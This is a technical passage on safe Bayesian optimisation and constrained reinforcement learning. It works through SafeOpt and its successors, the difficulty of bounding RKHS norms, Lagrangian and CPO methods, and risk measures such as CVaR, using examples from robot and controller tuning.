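Defining safety as performance worked for the first drone controller because its cost function penalised violent control. It caused a crash with a second, nonlinear controller, whose cost function measured only the drone's distance from its intended position. The search was tuning this controller's time constant and damping ratio. It reduced the time constant from 0.9 to as little as 0.3, which made the controller more aggressive. At that setting the controller also amplified measurement noise, and the drone crashed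 badly enough to end the experiment. The trials had performed well until then, so the crash was a sudden drop in performance, which violates the assumption that performance changes smoothly.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' remedy, SafeOpt-MC, models each safety quantity separately from performance, and a setting must satisfy every limit to qualify as safe. Because a badly controlled quadrotor tends to oscillate, they limited its angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. This limit was tight, since the manoeuvre is hard to perform below 0.4. With the limit in place, the search stopped shortening the time constant before flight became unsafe, and found better controllers by increasing the damping. In a further test, the quadrotor flew circles of one metre radius at 1 m/s with limits on tracking error and angular velocity, and it stayed within both in every trial. The researchers then added speed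 as an input to the model, which let them reuse the results from 1 m/s when tuning the quadrotor for 1.8 m/s.

A separate safety function also solves the problem of the fragile pipe, provided someone knows about it. The pipe bursts just above K = 1.5, with no earlier sign in the cost. But the margin between the pipe's limit and the pump's largest command, g(K) = 1.5 − K, shrinks steadily as K approaches that limit. The margin's true Lipschitz constant is 1, so, ignoring noise, a single trial at K = 1 measures a margin of 0.5 and certifies gains up to 1.5. If the user cautiously assumes a constant of L = 2, the search tries 1.25, then 1.375, then 1.4375, approaching the limit without crossing it. If the user assumes L = 0.5, the first trial certifies gains up to 2, and the next one may burst the pipe.

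SafeOpt-MC also comes with a less extreme formula for the confidence multiplier:

β = B + 4s √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s is the size of the measurement noise. With B = 2, s = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.1, β is about 3.2. (Here γ counts the measurements of performance and of every safety quantity together.) In their own experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2, and they point out that a constant β roughly limits the chance of a violation in each trial rather than over the whole search. The difference can be large. A normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations below its mean about 2.3% of the time, so 30 independent trials, each with its lower bound exactly at the threshold, would have an even chance of at least one violation. Most trials in a real search have more room than that.

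### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

SafeOpt tries the most uncertain candidate, whether that is a setting that might enlarge the safe set or one that might be the best within it. Comparing these uncertainties is awkward when safety and performance have different units, such as a temperature and a gripping force. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates the two tasks. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first tries only settings that might enlarge the safe set, until the set stops growing or a fixed number of trials has passed. It then runs an ordinary Bayesian optimiser inside the safe set.

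StageOpt's safety guarantee requires much the same assumptions as SafeOpt's: safe starting settings, known Lipschitz constants for the safety functions, bounded RKHS norms and well-behaved noise. Separating the search for safe settings from the search for the best one is useful when safety and performance require different measurements. In a clinical trial, for example, doctors can ask only whether a stimulus is comfortable in the first stage and measure its benefit later. In tests on patients with spinal cord injuries, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation pattern.

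However, the first stage can waste trials when the best setting is close to the start, because mapping the far side of the safe region then does nothing to improve the controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Turchetta and others that avoids this by learning about the safety of a setting only when the optimiser selects it as a candidate.

### Crossing an unsafe gap with a backup controller

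All of these methods search outwards from the starting settings. Suppose gains from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are safe, and those in between are not. A search that starts at 0.5 will never try 2.5, even if 2.5 would perform better, because no chain of safe settings connects them.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get across such gaps by exploiting the fact that a bad controller usually takes some time to do damage. SafeOpt chooses a setting and then lets the trial run to the end. GoSafe watches the plant during the trial and can switch to a backup controller before anything breaks. It works in three stages:

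1. Run SafeOpt from the plant's usual starting state.
2. Start trials from other states as well, to learn which controllers keep the plant safe from which states. These controllers become the backups.
3. Try settings outside the safe set. If the plant reaches the edge of the region for which a backup exists, the backup takes over. If the trial finishes without help, the new setting joins the safe set, and the first two stages resume around it.

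A setting that triggered the backup may still have been safe, so GoSafe can return to it later if the region with backups has grown. GoSafe's safety theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's, but it also requires continuous monitoring of the plant's state. GoSafe can find the best controller overall only if that controller keeps the plant inside the region with backups when the plant starts from its usual state.

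Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The first stage took 20 trials and the second 100, and most trials in the third stage ended with the backup taking over. The search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. They repeated the whole procedure several times, and the pole never fell. The improvement was small for more than 100 extra trials, although another machine might gain much more from reaching a second safe region.

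The second stage is the bottleneck, because the number of possible starting states grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) reports that having more than three state variables is already difficult. Its method gets backups as a by-product of ordinary safe trials. If a controller takes the plant safely through a state, it is also a safe backup for that state, however the plant arrives there, provided the state includes everything that affects what happens next. One trial can supply a backup for every state that the computer recorded.

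During a risky trial, GoSafeOpt compares the plant's current state x with its stored pairs, each consisting of a state xₛ and the controller a that passed safely through it. The trial continues as long as at least one pair satisfies

l(a) ≥ Lₓ (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ),

where l(a) is the lower bound on that controller's safety margin, Lₓ is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between states, and Ξ is the furthest that the state can move between measurements. With l(a) = 0.5, Lₓ = 2 and Ξ = 0.1, the plant has to stay within 0.15 of the stored state. Otherwise the backup takes over. Both Lₓ and Ξ are additional numbers that the user must know, and too low a value for either can make the switch come too late.

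The guarantee also applies only to limits on the plant's state at each moment, such as its distance from a wall, and not to limits on total damage over a trial. The risky controller and the backup could each stay within a total damage limit when run alone but exceed it when both run in the same trial.

Sukhija and colleagues first simulated a robot arm reaching for a target, running 20 searches of 200 trials each. GoSafeOpt found a safe region that SafeOpt could not reach, and a considerably better controller. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures happened while GoSafeOpt was running ordinary SafeOpt steps, so the backup mechanism did not cause them.

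They then tuned three stiffness settings on a real seven-jointed arm, a Franka Emika Panda, as it followed a path near a wall. In three searches of 50 trials each, neither GoSafeOpt nor a version of SafeOpt for larger problems violated the limit. GoSafeOpt found the better controller, which followed the path more closely than the manufacturer's settings did. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real arm had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt's advantage may have come from searching more widely within a single one. They also used a simulator to help choose the kernel and β, then refined other parameters in safe preliminary trials on the arm.

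### When some failures are acceptable

Avoiding every failure takes extra trials. Baumann and colleagues compared GoSafe with constrained expected improvement, a popular method that discourages unsafe trials but allows them. Constrained expected improvement found a similar controller for the pendulum in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. They had given it a kernel that assumes smoother functions, which partly explains why it needed fewer trials. These failures are acceptable on a pendulum if someone is willing to reset the pole, but Baumann and colleagues point out that they would cause severe damage on a more fragile machine.

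Constrained expected improvement scores each candidate by multiplying how much it is expected to improve on the best result so far by the probability that it respects the limit. Suppose one setting has an expected improvement of 1.0 and a 30% chance of being safe, and another has 0.2 and 99%. The scores are 0.30 and 0.198, so the search tries the first setting, despite its 70% chance of breaking the limit. Like other forms of constrained optimisation, the method requires only the final controller to be acceptable. On real hardware, this is reasonable when a violation only produces a bad result, such as too much overshoot. Stenger and colleagues mention a machine tool and a four-legged robot among the hardware that researchers have tuned this way.

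Many machines can tolerate a few failures, but not an unlimited number. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an industrial drill. Trying a few bad settings may break drill bits, but the search could find settings that make the drill much faster. Constrained optimisation doesn't limit the number of failures, so it could break many bits. SafeOpt would break none if its assumptions held, but it might miss a better region elsewhere. The paper's algorithm doesn't need a safe starting point, and it lets the user limit both failures and trials. It adjusts its risk to how many of each remain, exploring safely while it can still learn from the safe areas and then searching further afield.

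A failure budget suits machines whose failures are all about equally severe, and whose owner can say in advance how many they can tolerate. It works poorly when severity varies widely, because the budget counts a broken drill bit and a broken spindle equally. Marco and colleagues exclude safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving, where a single failure may kill someone.

Some failures also leave the optimiser without a score to learn from, as when an emergency stop ends a trial after two seconds. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) addresses this case with a four-legged robot that learns to jump, where a successful trial returns a reward and a failed one returns only the fact that it failed. The usual fix is to give every failure a fixed penalty, but the right size is hard to choose. A small penalty may not keep the search away from settings that fail, while a huge one creates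 an abrupt change in the data that a smooth Gaussian process fits badly, distorting its predictions for good settings nearby.

As an alternative, *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* uses a Gaussian process that handles both numerical results and failures. Stenger and colleagues describe a simpler method, which replaces the missing cost with a pessimistic prediction from the current model. If the model had predicted a cost of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the search could record the crashed trial as 5.0. This makes the setting unattractive without creating an abrupt jump in the modelled cost. Both methods need a machine that can survive the crash, or an independent cut-out that ends the trial before it does damage. They help the search learn from crashes, but they don't limit how many occur or how severe they are.

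## When the guarantees of safe Bayesian optimisation fail

SafeOpt's safety theorem applies to a search that calculates its confidence multiplier β from a formula, and hardly anyone has run that search. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that did so. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 for the quadrotor, Baumann and colleagues used 3 for GoSafe, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4 for GoSafeOpt. (The original SafeOpt paper doesn't report its exact settings, but its description suggests a shortcut there too.)

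One reason for using a constant instead of the formulas is that the formulas are extremely conservative. Another is that the information term γ is hard to compute exactly. It is the most that any sequence of trials of a given length could reveal about the function, so an exact calculation has to compare all possible sequences.

### Why two standard deviations are not enough

SafeOpt's safety guarantee requires its confidence band to contain the function at every setting and after every trial. A band of two standard deviations either side of the prediction has about a 95% probability, under the Gaussian process model, of containing the function's value at any one setting. The 95% figure also assumes that the function was drawn at random from the model, whereas a real machine has one fixed function. If the model suits that function poorly, the band can miss part of it in nearly every run.

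Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the Gaussian process's uncertainty band fails to contain the whole function. They generated 100 functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they produced 10,000 data sets by measuring it at 100 random points with fresh noise. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel, length scale and noise level, so only the choice of β = 2 was questionable. On average, the band failed to contain the whole function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

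The standard deviation across the 100 functions was 3,882, which is larger than the average. It would have been about 4,450 if the band had either always or never failed for each function. The results must have been fairly close to that pattern, with the band nearly always holding for many functions and nearly always failing for a sizeable minority. An engineer with one machine can't tell in advance which group its function belongs to.

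A confidence band can fail without causing an unsafe trial, for instance if the function rises above the top of the band. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2 on a single function, with all the other inputs correct or slightly cautious. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. They had picked this function because it produced many violations, which is a fair way to test a theorem that covers every function satisfying its assumptions, but the result is not a typical failure rate.

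A modified version, Real-β-SafeOpt, restores a valid β and otherwise keeps the original algorithm. It uses a newer formula for β, which replaces γ with a quantity that the computer can calculate from the settings already tried. The user has to supply a limit on the noise and an upper bound B on the function's RKHS norm. In tests on the same function, with a permitted failure probability of 1%, none of the 10,000 runs had a violation when B was set to the true norm of 10. When B was set to 2.5, 1,338 runs had violations, although a 1% failure rate would have allowed only about 100.

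A valid β therefore solves the problem for a user who knows the norm.

### A number that engineers don't have

The RKHS norm measures how hard it is to build a function out of copies of the kernel. The kernel k has the shape of a bump with height 1. Placing bumps at various settings xᵢ, scaling each by a factor aᵢ and adding them up gives a function

q(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …,

and the square of its norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j, including each bump paired with itself. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Two bumps of heights 3 and 4, too far apart to overlap, have a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5.

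Fine detail raises the norm far more than height does. The common squared exponential kernel is a bump with the shape exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance from the centre and the *length scale* ℓ sets the width. A function consisting of one such bump, with height 1 and the kernel's width, has a norm of 1. If the bump is only 75% as wide, the norm is 1.26. If it is 70% as wide, which would be hard to tell apart from 75% on a graph, the norm is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply for any β.

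Measurements can show that a function's norm is at least a certain size. With a kernel of height 1, a function that reaches 3 somewhere must have a norm of at least 3. But no finite set of trials can give an upper bound, because the function could always have a narrow bump between two of the settings tried. Mathematicians can also express the norm in several other ways, for example as a kind of energy that counts rapid variation more heavily than slow variation. These explain what the norm means, but in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) know of no practically relevant case in which anyone has used them to turn realistic knowledge about a problem into an upper bound. They tell control engineers that established engineering knowledge can't currently provide one.

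Setting the norm bound B very high as a precaution doesn't work either, because β is always at least B, and too large a β keeps the search at its starting settings. Repeating trials there helps only slowly, since it takes about four trials to halve the standard deviation. Without a way to estimate the norm, nobody can tell whether a value of 20 is well above the true norm or only a tenth of it.

### How much caution is enough?

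Fiedler and colleagues compared these choices on 100 functions with a true norm of 10, running each version of the search 10,000 times per function. In the table, a final performance of 0% means performance at the safety threshold, and 100% means that of the best setting anywhere.

| Search | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
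|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm too low (2.5) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm too high (20) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With the correct norm, the search never broke the limit, but almost a third of its runs failed to start. Doubling the norm more than doubled that share.

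The first row supports the reply that a constant β still makes the search usefully cautious. About 96% of the runs had no violation, nearly all the runs started, and the final controllers were better than those from the search with a valid guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues also accept that constant values have worked well in published applications. On a machine that can survive an occasional bad trial, β = 2 is a sensible choice and more useful than a guarantee that often leaves the machine at its old settings.

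Nobody can say how cautious β = 2 is on a particular machine. It led to violations in under 4% of runs on average but in over 28% on the worst function. Raising β to 3 or 4 should reduce violations, but by an unknown amount. An engineer would normally try several values and keep one that causes no failures, but each test has to run on the machine, and SafeOpt is meant for machines on which even one failure is unacceptable. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that in practice the method provides "cautious behavior" but doesn't enforce a hard limit.

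However, a little extra caution seems to have little downside. The second row has the same final performance as the first and almost 80% fewer runs with violations, even though its β was calculated from a norm four times too small.

The average in that row is also misleading. The theorem limits the failure probability to 1% for each function separately. Across all functions, 0.859% of runs failed, but on one function the search failed more than 13 times as often. Reporting only the average would have made this look like a success.

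### Length scales

A valid β also depends on the right kernel, and above all on its length scale. Suppose there has been one noise-free trial, and the model's standard deviation far from any data is 1. At a distance of 0.5 from the trial, a squared exponential kernel gives a standard deviation of 0.47 if its length scale is 1, but 0.12 if its length scale is 4. If the true length scale is 1 and the model uses 4, then β = 2 gives about as much protection at that distance as β = 0.5 would with the correct length scale.

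Fiedler and colleagues tried this fourfold error with the Matérn kernel, another common choice, again giving Real-β-SafeOpt a norm of 10. Roughly a tenth of the runs had violations, though the paper's figures of 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function can't both be right. A length scale five times too short slowed the search instead. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale had little effect on search performance.

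The error has also caused trouble outside such synthetic tests. In 2019, Wischnewski and others described a method that lets an autonomous racing car gradually demand more acceleration from its tyres. Stenger and colleagues note that Wischnewski's group reported safety violations and traced them to badly chosen Gaussian process settings.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often re-estimates the length scale as results come in. This is risky in a safe search because the early results all come from a small region where the plant behaves well. The five cautious trials on the simplified tank fitted a smooth parabola almost perfectly, and a model that learned its length scale from them would have been very confident about gains at which the tank is unstable. Many safe searches therefore fix the length scale in advance, usually at a short value, to prevent early results from making the model overconfident.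 But Stenger and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear how to choose this value for an unknown plant.

### Noise that the formula doesn't expect

The usual formulas for β assume that measurement noise has the same limited spread at every setting and that extreme values are very rare. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, list cases where these assumptions fail. Network delays and radar or lidar measurements produce extreme values more often than the formulas allow, and in controller tuning the noise often depends on the setting. For example, an aggressive controller may give much less repeatable results than a gentle one.

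They replace the formula's noise term with a simulation. Before each decision, the computer generates random noise values and takes the largest as its bound on the real noise. A standard result called the *scenario approach* gives the number of values it needs. If the user measures a single quantity and wants to be 99.9% confident that the next real noise value has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the bound, the computer needs 71 values for the first trial and 128 for the twentieth. The number grows because the confidence has to cover all the trials together.

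The method needs a realistic noise generator, which is easier to obtain than a formula for every kind of noise but still requires knowledge of the sensor and the plant. The user must also still know the RKHS norm, which is the larger problem. Tokmak and colleagues simply set it to 1 in their experiments.

Those experiments are weak evidence for the new bounds. In one simulation, the noise had frequent extreme values and grew with the setting. The standard method broke the limit and the new one did not. But the standard method's noise parameter was 0.00001, while the simulated noise at a setting of 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Any method would struggle with a noise level wrong by a factor of 10,000, so the comparison shows little about the effect of extreme values. In the other main test, the new method tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation, but the test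 assumed ordinary noise, which the standard formulas can also handle.

### Using only a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues go further and remove the Gaussian process from the safety decision altogether. Their method, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), still uses the model to choose among safe settings. To decide which settings are safe, it uses only the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a trial at setting s with a measured result y, another setting x joins the safe set if

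y − E − L·d(s, x) ≥ h.

With h = 0, L = 2 and E = 0.1, a result of 0.5 at a gain of 1.0 certifies every gain from 0.8 to 1.2 as safe, because the true value at s is at least y − E and can fall by at most L per unit of distance. This argument doesn't involve probability, so if L and E are correct and the starting settings are safe, the search never tries an unsafe setting. The user can adjust β and the kernel freely, because they affect only how efficiently the search explores.

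The errors don't have to average to zero either, so LoSBO tolerates a sensor that always reads 1 cm low, as long as E is large enough to include that centimetre.

Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering an E of up to twice the largest error. Noise can make a setting just inside the safety limit look unsafe when measured, which might trigger an emergency stop on a real plant. In the example, doubling E to 0.2 prevents such false alarms and narrows the certified gains to between 0.85 and 1.15.

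On the same 100 functions as in the table, LoSBO had no violations, only 0.018% of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.90%, the best of all. However, Fiedler and colleagues had calculated L from the simulated functions and added 10%. An engineer's estimate of L will rarely be that close. The guarantee disappears if the estimate is too low, as with the fragile pipe, and the search slows down or stops if it is too high.

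For a controller that can become unstable, L may be very large. On the simplified tank, the cost at a gain of 2.1 rises by about 80,000 per unit of gain. Suppose the limit on the cost is 5 and a trial measures a cost of 1 without noise. If L has to hold for every gain up to 2.1, that trial certifies only gains within 4/80,000 = 0.00005 of the one tested. Capping the recorded cost avoids much of this problem. If the computer records every cost above 6 as 6, the steep part of the curve no longer counts, the largest slope is about 65, and the same trial certifies gains up to 0.06 away. A safety quantity that changes steadily, such as the margin between the largest command and the pipe's limit, is better still.

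The user can't safely estimate L from trials on the plant, because those trials would have to be safe before L is known. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues add sensitivity analysis, but warn that the task isn't trivial. Engineers can at least check or dispute a claim such as "The temperature won't rise by more than 5 degrees if we increase this gain by 0.1", whereas they can't express a bound on an RKHS norm in such terms. Menn and others have since applied the approach to a car's steering controller.

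LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores some functions badly, though they never came across one. Like SafeOpt, it needs a finite list of candidates, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, doesn't need the list and keeps the safety proof. The team ran it on test functions with up to ten parameters.

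### Allowing a fixed share of violations

Another way out is to stop demanding that every trial be safe. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, let the user choose the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials, α. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, then keeps to it whatever the safety function looks like. (This is a different Zhang from the one with the water tanks.)

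The method adjusts β during the search using a running violation score. Each unsafe trial raises the score, and each safe trial lowers it a little. When the score is 0 or below, β is 0, and the search relies on the model's prediction without any margin. As the score rises towards 1, β grows without limit. At 1 or above, the search may run only the starting settings, which the user knows to be safe.

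In an example with 50 trials and α = 0.3, the account starts at 0. With the step size that Zhang and colleagues used, one violation raises it to 1.45, so the next trial has to use a starting setting. That safe trial lowers the account to 0.90, which gives β = 1.6. A second lowers it to 0.35, which gives β = 0.45, and after a third β is back at 0. This guarantees at most 15 violations in 50 trials, because the search always returns to known safe settings when the account is too high.

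In a simulation without noise, SafeOpt ran with a kernel three times too wide. It is meant to allow no violations, yet after 25 trials more than 30% had been unsafe. With the same wrong kernel, SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% limit on unsafe trials throughout and found a slightly better setting.

The guarantee needs no RKHS norm or Lipschitz constant, but it does need feedback on whether each trial was safe. If the feedback is noisy, the method counts borderline results as unsafe, and the user has to know how often large errors occur. More importantly, SAFE-BOCP treats the permitted violations as a budget to use up. With β at 0, it will run a setting to which the model assigns a 50% probability of being unsafe. One of the tests on real data recommended films, where a violation was a film that the viewer rated below 4 out of 5, and thirty bad recommendations in a hundred are tolerable. Like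 other methods with a failure budget, SAFE-BOCP could suit a drill with cheap bits, but not a reactor.

### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) applies the scenario approach to the function itself. The engineer specifies how to generate random functions that could plausibly describe the plant, by adding up chosen shapes with random weights. The computer generates many of these functions, adjusts each to agree with the trials so far after allowing for noise, and uses the highest and lowest values at each setting as the edges of its band. A setting counts as safe if the whole band lies above the limit there.

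The band requires neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant, and the random functions used to build it may include sudden jumps, which ordinary Gaussian process models handle badly. Building the band can take a lot of computing. For one function on a grid of 1,000 settings, the standard theory requires 21,338 random functions. Only a few dozen of these touch the edge of the band, so most don't matter. By counting the ones that touch the edge, Tokmak and colleagues could stop after generating 1,877 functions, and the band was also narrower over most of the range.

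They then tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, with limits of 90° on the arm's angle and 45° on the pole's. The search ran 20 trials without a violation, and the pole wobbled far less under the final controller than under the first.

The guarantee behind this experiment applies to each trial separately and, with the settings used, allows a 10% chance of failure in each. If all 20 trials had carried that full risk independently, the chance of finishing without a violation, as the experiment did, would have been only 12%. So the search was probably much safer than the guarantee required, and the extra safety must have come from the recipe or the pendulum, since the theorem doesn't account for it.

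The recipe also requires the user to choose a length scale again. On the pendulum, the shapes were Matérn kernels with a length scale of 0.01, on gains scaled to run from 0 to 1. This length scale is short and therefore cautious. A recipe that generates functions much smoother than the real one will produce a band that is too narrow, and Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong recipe to future work.

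Even a perfect recipe gives a probability averaged over all the functions it could generate. In the tests by Fiedler and colleagues, only 3.95% of SafeOpt's runs with β = 2 had a violation, so it would have met a 10% limit on average. But someone whose machine had the worst function would have faced a risk of more than 28%.

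## Reinforcement learning with limits on expected cost

Deep reinforcement learning rarely builds a safe set the way SafeOpt does, because a neural network with ten thousand weights has too many possible settings for an algorithm to certify one by one. Instead, its standard safety constraint limits the average cost over episodes.

### A reward and a budget

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the usual formulation, the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds a second signal to ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy receives a reward r and also a cost c, which measures something the designer wants to limit. For the double tank, c could be 1 whenever the lower tank is above its maximum level and 0 otherwise. If J_R is the usual expected sum of discounted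 rewards, the cost has a total of the same kind:

J_C = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The task is to maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d, where the designer chooses the budget d. E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce. A problem can have several costs, such as one for high water and another for pump wear, each with its own budget.

The discount factor γ can distort the limit. To limit the probability of failure, designers often set a cost of 1 for entering a failed state and 0 for everything else. J_C is then the probability of failure, except that later failures count for less. With γ = 0.99 and two-second steps, a failure after ten minutes counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A controller that lets a tank overflow after ten minutes in every episode therefore meets a 5% limit. Some benchmarks avoid this by summing undiscounted costs over fixed-length episodes.

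A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but was meant to stay inside an area narrower than the circle. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty weight was 1, and when the weight was 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. A designer can't tell in advance which weight will produce the desired behaviour, but can decide on a limit such as "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode".

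### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, look for the right weight during training. They combine the reward and the constraint into one expression,

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where the *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate J_C.
2. Train the policy as usual, but with r − λc in place of the reward r.
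3. Update the price: λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.

The penalty weight rises while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The weight never goes below 0, because a negative weight would reward violations.

Training usually starts with λ = 0, so the first policies learn from the reward alone, and λ begins to rise only after a batch of episodes exceeds the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and a policy trained with a given λ has an expected cost of 60 − 10λ. The policy then meets the limit exactly at λ = 3.5. With a step size of η = 0.02, the first five policies have expected costs of about 60, 53, 47, 43 and 39, and after ten updates the cost is still about 29, so every policy up to that point exceeds the limit.

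With a larger η, the cost reaches the budget sooner but overshoots it. With η = 0.16, the costs are 60, 4, 38, 17 and 30. Each round multiplies the distance from the budget by 1 − 10η, so training behaves like the simplified tank with a gain of K = 10η, and it never settles if η is 0.2 or more. In real training, the policy needs many updates to respond to a new penalty weight, and that delay encourages oscillation.

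The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same connection to control theory. The multiplier adds up past errors, like the integral term in an industrial controller. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel therefore added proportional and derivative terms in 2020, which turned the update into a PID controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances. This reduced the oscillation in simulated tasks, but its use on real robots is still future work.

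Starting with a high multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 on a simple simulated robot, the robot stayed within its limit, but its performance could suffer substantially. The protection may also fade, because a robot that can barely move causes little cost, so the multiplier falls. The four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could.

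### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to check the limit on expected cost before each update instead of reacting afterwards. CPO predicts a new policy's cost from data collected with the old policy.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* A_C of an action, which is the extra cost to expect from taking that action once and then going back to the old policy. CPO looks for the new policy with the best predicted reward that satisfies

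J_C(old) + (average A_C) / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

The average covers the states that the old policy visited and the actions that the new policy would take there. If the old policy has an expected cost of 20, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's actions may have an average cost advantage of up to 0.05.

But the new policy will also visit other states. If it drives faster, it will reach corners at speeds missing from the old data. CPO therefore allows only small changes. It requires the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how differently they choose their actions, to stay below a small number δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

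J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's expected cost advantage in the state where it is largest.

The proof therefore allows every update to exceed the budget, and the permitted excess can be large. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 1,400 times ε, so the cost may exceed the budget by 14 if ε is 0.01 and by 140 if ε is 0.1. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so a permitted excess of 140 places no limit on the cost. Reducing the excess to 1 when ε is 0.1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the budget, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use.

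Even this loose bound assumes exact costs and an exact solution. The working algorithm instead uses linear approximations of the reward and cost around the current policy, and estimates everything from a limited batch of episodes. Suppose a policy's true cost is 30, and the costs of individual episodes have a standard deviation of 30. An average over 30 episodes then has a standard error of about 5.5, so in nearly one batch in five the policy will appear to meet a budget of 25.

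CPO has two remedies for such errors. If no small step appears to satisfy the budget, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. It can also build in a safety margin by adding a cost whenever a learned model predicts that the robot may soon enter an unsafe state.

In simulated tests with 5 or 10 seeds per task, CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. Most of these comparisons measured the cost including the margin, because the algorithms limited that quantity. In a separate test that measured the true cost, CPO stayed close to the limit even without the margin.

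### What an average can hide

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1. If 99% of a policy's episodes cost 10 and the other 1% cost 1,000, the expected cost is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9. The policy meets a budget of 25, even though the plant is in an unsafe state throughout 1% of episodes. A policy whose episodes all cost 26 would exceed the budget.

Training may even push the first policy in the wrong direction. Its expected cost is 5.1 below the budget, so on average a Lagrangian method lowers the multiplier, which reduces the penalty for further violations. Individual batches are misleading too. A batch of 30 episodes has a 74% chance of containing no bad episode, in which case its average cost is 10. One bad episode raises the average to 43. The multiplier therefore falls after about three batches in four and rises sharply after the others, even if the policy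 hasn't changed.

None of this is a flaw in the algorithms, because a policy with an expected cost of 19.9 satisfies the constraint and even a perfect optimiser could return it. A limit on expected cost suits harm that adds up gradually and that the owner can spread over many episodes, such as fuel use or ordinary wear, but it is poorly suited to sudden, severe damage such as a burst pipe.

### Limits on the worst episodes

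One alternative is to limit how often an episode goes badly, such as by requiring that at most 1% of episodes cost more than 100. The policy in the example only just meets this constraint, and would still meet it if its bad episodes cost ten times as much.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) also takes severity into account. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, with the share of episodes chosen by the designer. In the example, one in five of the worst 5% of episodes costs 1,000 and the others cost 10, so the CVaR is 208. For the worst 1%, it is 1,000. A limit of 25 on either would rule the policy out.

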